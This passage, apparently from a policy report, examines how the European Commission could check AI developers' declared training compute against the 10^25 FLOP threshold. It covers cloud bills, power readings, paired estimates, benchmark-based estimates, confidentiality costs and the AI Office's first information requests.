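| Record | Who holds it | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills | Cloud company | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Utilisation, number format, purpose of the work |
| Chip counts | Chip makers, data-centre owners | The largest run the owner could carry out | Whether the run took place |
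| Electricity readings | Power suppliers, data-centre operators | Roughly how much hardware ran, and when | What the hardware computed |
| Data-centre logs | Data-centre operator, often the developer | Hours, utilisation, activity at each stage | Whether an outsider can trust them |

Cloud bills are the closest equivalent to a wage report. The cloud company wants payment for every chip-hour, so it has little reason to leave any out. Ansari considers these records usable now because cloud companies already collect data on chips, power and network traffic to run their businesses. Software can also help separate AI training from other work. In one set of tests on ten model designs, it identified training with 95% accuracy, though only where users cooperated.

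Ecuador's tax records usually gave a minimum for revenue, so a firm that declared less had almost certainly declared too little. Cloud bills are less useful because, as Erben and colleagues point out, they give only a maximum for the size of a training run. An honest developer will normally declare less than that maximum, since chips never run at full speed and some of their work doesn't count toward the declared figure.

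A bill is therefore more useful for clearing a developer than for proving that it understated its compute. If the bill shows 2,000 H100s for 25 days, the chips could have performed at most 8.5×10^24 operations at full 8-bit speed, so that run alone can't have crossed the European threshold. A bill for 10,000 chips over the same period wouldn't settle whether the run crossed it.

Chip counts are less specific. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a register of large clusters, using public announcements, reports from owners and chip makers' records of large sales. The revoked American order required companies to report clusters with a peak above 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size reaches 10^25 FLOP in about three days. A register would therefore give the Commission a list of companies to question, but very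 little information about any one model.

Electricity readings can show that a cluster was busy. According to Ansari, the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, a steady 150 kilowatts. A climate simulation can have a similar power profile, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would wrongly suggest AI training. A regulator could also convert energy use into chip-hours and compare those with the developer's declaration, but it would still have to assume a utilisation rate to get from chip-hours to FLOP.

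European developers must already document the known or estimated energy consumption of their models. That figure is useful for comparison, but it is also self-declared unless a power supplier or data-centre operator confirms it.

Data-centre logs contain the most information, and can show how utilisation changed during a run and which stage of training the chips were working on. Their value as independent evidence depends on who runs the data centre. Google, for instance, is both a cloud company and an AI developer, so its logs are not third-party evidence about its own training.

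When a developer owns its data centres, the chip maker still knows what it sold and the power supplier knows how much electricity the site used. But the regulator depends on the developer's own logs and staff to find out the chips' utilisation and which model they were training. An outside auditor could inspect those logs, much as an accredited verifier must check measured values under the carbon border charge.

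Chips might eventually provide independent records of the computation they perform. H100s already have counters that track operations, but these are meant for debugging. Ansari cites an estimate that reliable metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips.

### Two estimates from one developer

Outside records have many gaps, so several proposals in Erben and colleagues' study for the Joint Research Centre start with the developer's own figures. The researchers want each developer to file both a hardware-based and a parameter-based estimate, whereas the Commission's guidelines let a developer choose one method.

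The two estimates differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so a small gap is no cause for suspicion. Erben and colleagues treat a gap of more than ten times as implausible and as evidence of non-compliance. The regulator could then ask for the inputs to both formulas. Erben and colleagues don't say what to do about a gap of three or five times, which is larger than normal error but well below their limit. It would make sense to ask questions at much smaller gaps than ten times, because that is the full difference between the European and American thresholds.

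The hardware estimate can be higher than the parameter estimate simply because it normally includes everything the chips did, and some of that work doesn't count towards the total. If the parameter estimate is clearly higher, at least one input is probably wrong, since training can't take more operations than the chips performed.

This comparison is good at catching mistakes. If a developer forgot to count repeated passes over its data, for example, the hardware estimate would show that the parameter estimate was too low. But both estimates come from the same company, and Erben and colleagues accept that comparing them would not detect fraudulent reporting. Detecting fraud would require the regulator or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware.

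Using a default utilisation would weaken the comparison. If real utilisation is between 20% and 60%, a default of 50% could put the hardware estimate anywhere from a sixth below the true value to two and a half times the true value. If one estimate were double the other, an inspector couldn't tell whether the developer had made a mistake or the default was a poor fit for its cluster.

### Leaving out the minor techniques

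To limit paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out minor techniques that together use less than 20% of total training compute. The developer would certify that the omitted techniques were below this limit, and the regulator could still ask it to count any of them. They chose 20% by rounding up the typical error that remains after averaging the two estimates, because they see little point in tracking items smaller than the error in the total.

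However, leaving work out always lowers the total, whereas errors can raise or lower it. A developer that omitted just under 20% of a run of 1.2×10^25 FLOP would declare about 9.7×10^24, which is below the 10^25 threshold. For any declared total between 8×10^24 and 10^25, the omission alone could hide a true total above 10^25. The regulator could keep most of the saving by requiring a full count only in that range.

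The saving may be small anyway, since a developer has to measure the minor techniques at least roughly before certifying that they use less than 20%.

A technique's share of compute is also a poor guide to its effect on capability. Post-training turned DeepSeek-R1's base model into a reasoning model but took about 20% of the compute, which puts one of the most important steps in R1's development right at the limit. Erben and colleagues recognise this problem, so they let the regulator request details of any technique, but the regulator would first have to know that the technique existed.

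### Comparing test scores with declared compute

Anyone with access to a model can test it, so benchmark scores provide evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's records. Erben and colleagues propose using the scores to look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. A regulator would estimate compute from the scores, as Epoch AI does for models with few published details.

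The estimate should combine many benchmarks, because compute predicts average performance much better than performance on a single task. The method requires no access to trade secrets. It can also be used on models that nobody has reported, or for spot checks on models whose developers say they are far below the threshold.

The main weakness of estimating compute from a model's performance is that a model can also do well because its developer found a better way to train it. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, a curve based on two-year-old models will overstate a new model's compute eightfold. An honest developer with an efficient method would then look the same as one that had understated its compute.

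An unusually high score is therefore a good reason to ask questions, but not to impose a fine. Even if the declared compute is correct, asking may reveal a model that the Commission should designate for its capabilities.

### Confidentiality and cost

The parameter-based estimate requires details of the model's design and the size of its dataset, which developers may regard as trade secrets. The hardware method uses chip numbers and running times, which are usually less sensitive. This is one reason Erben and colleagues generally prefer the hardware method for regulation, although the concern about secrecy is in tension with their proposal to require both. A regulator could reduce the risk of exposing trade secrets by first asking for only the total from each method, then requesting the sensitive inputs if the totals disagree.

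Cloud companies have their own reasons to object to sharing information about workloads, since their customers expect them to keep it private. It is unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand this information from them. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments or have to enforce European law abroad.

As an alternative, Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud company for records and submit them as proof. Developers whose records support their declarations would have the most reason to take part. The Commission could then at least concentrate on the others, though it couldn't treat a refusal as proof of a false figure.

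The volume of data is a more practical problem. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every 30 minutes, and logs for every chip would be unwieldy. Erben and colleagues would accept the average number of chips, their average utilisation and the total running time. They also warn that verification makes a company's monitoring systems more complex and could add substantial costs. Those costs would be easier to justify for developers close to 10^25 FLOP than for the many smaller ones near 10^23.

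### The AI Office's first requests

The Commission can already use its enforcement powers to obtain much of the developer's side of this evidence. 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that developers of general-purpose models must document their training compute and training time, and that the Commission's AI Office can demand this documentation.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act. That article covers model evaluation, risk reduction, serious incidents and cybersecurity.

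Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked companies how they prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The Commission sent no request to some developers because it had already been in close contact with them.

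Virkkunen did not list training compute among the subjects of the requests, and Article 55 doesn't cover it. The requests may still have included it, since Mätzler says the AI Office now expects developers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. For most models, that check relies on the developer's own compute figure. A developer that wrongly estimated its model's compute at below 10^25 FLOP might never have received the additional questions.

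The requests understandably prioritized security, since they followed a series of incidents at AI companies. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the Commission would take every step needed to make companies comply. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases.

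The Commission is in a stronger position than Ecuador's tax office was. If a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission can ask again and then fine it for failing to respond. Its power to evaluate models is less useful for checking compute, because tests on a finished model show what it can do and give only a rough idea of how much computation went into training it.

The AI Office has also opened reporting channels for the public, for companies that build products on other developers' models, and for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel may be the most useful for checking training compute, particularly when a developer owns its data centres. An engineer who worked on a run may know which model the chips were training and how efficiently they performed, information that no chip maker or power supplier can give the Commission.
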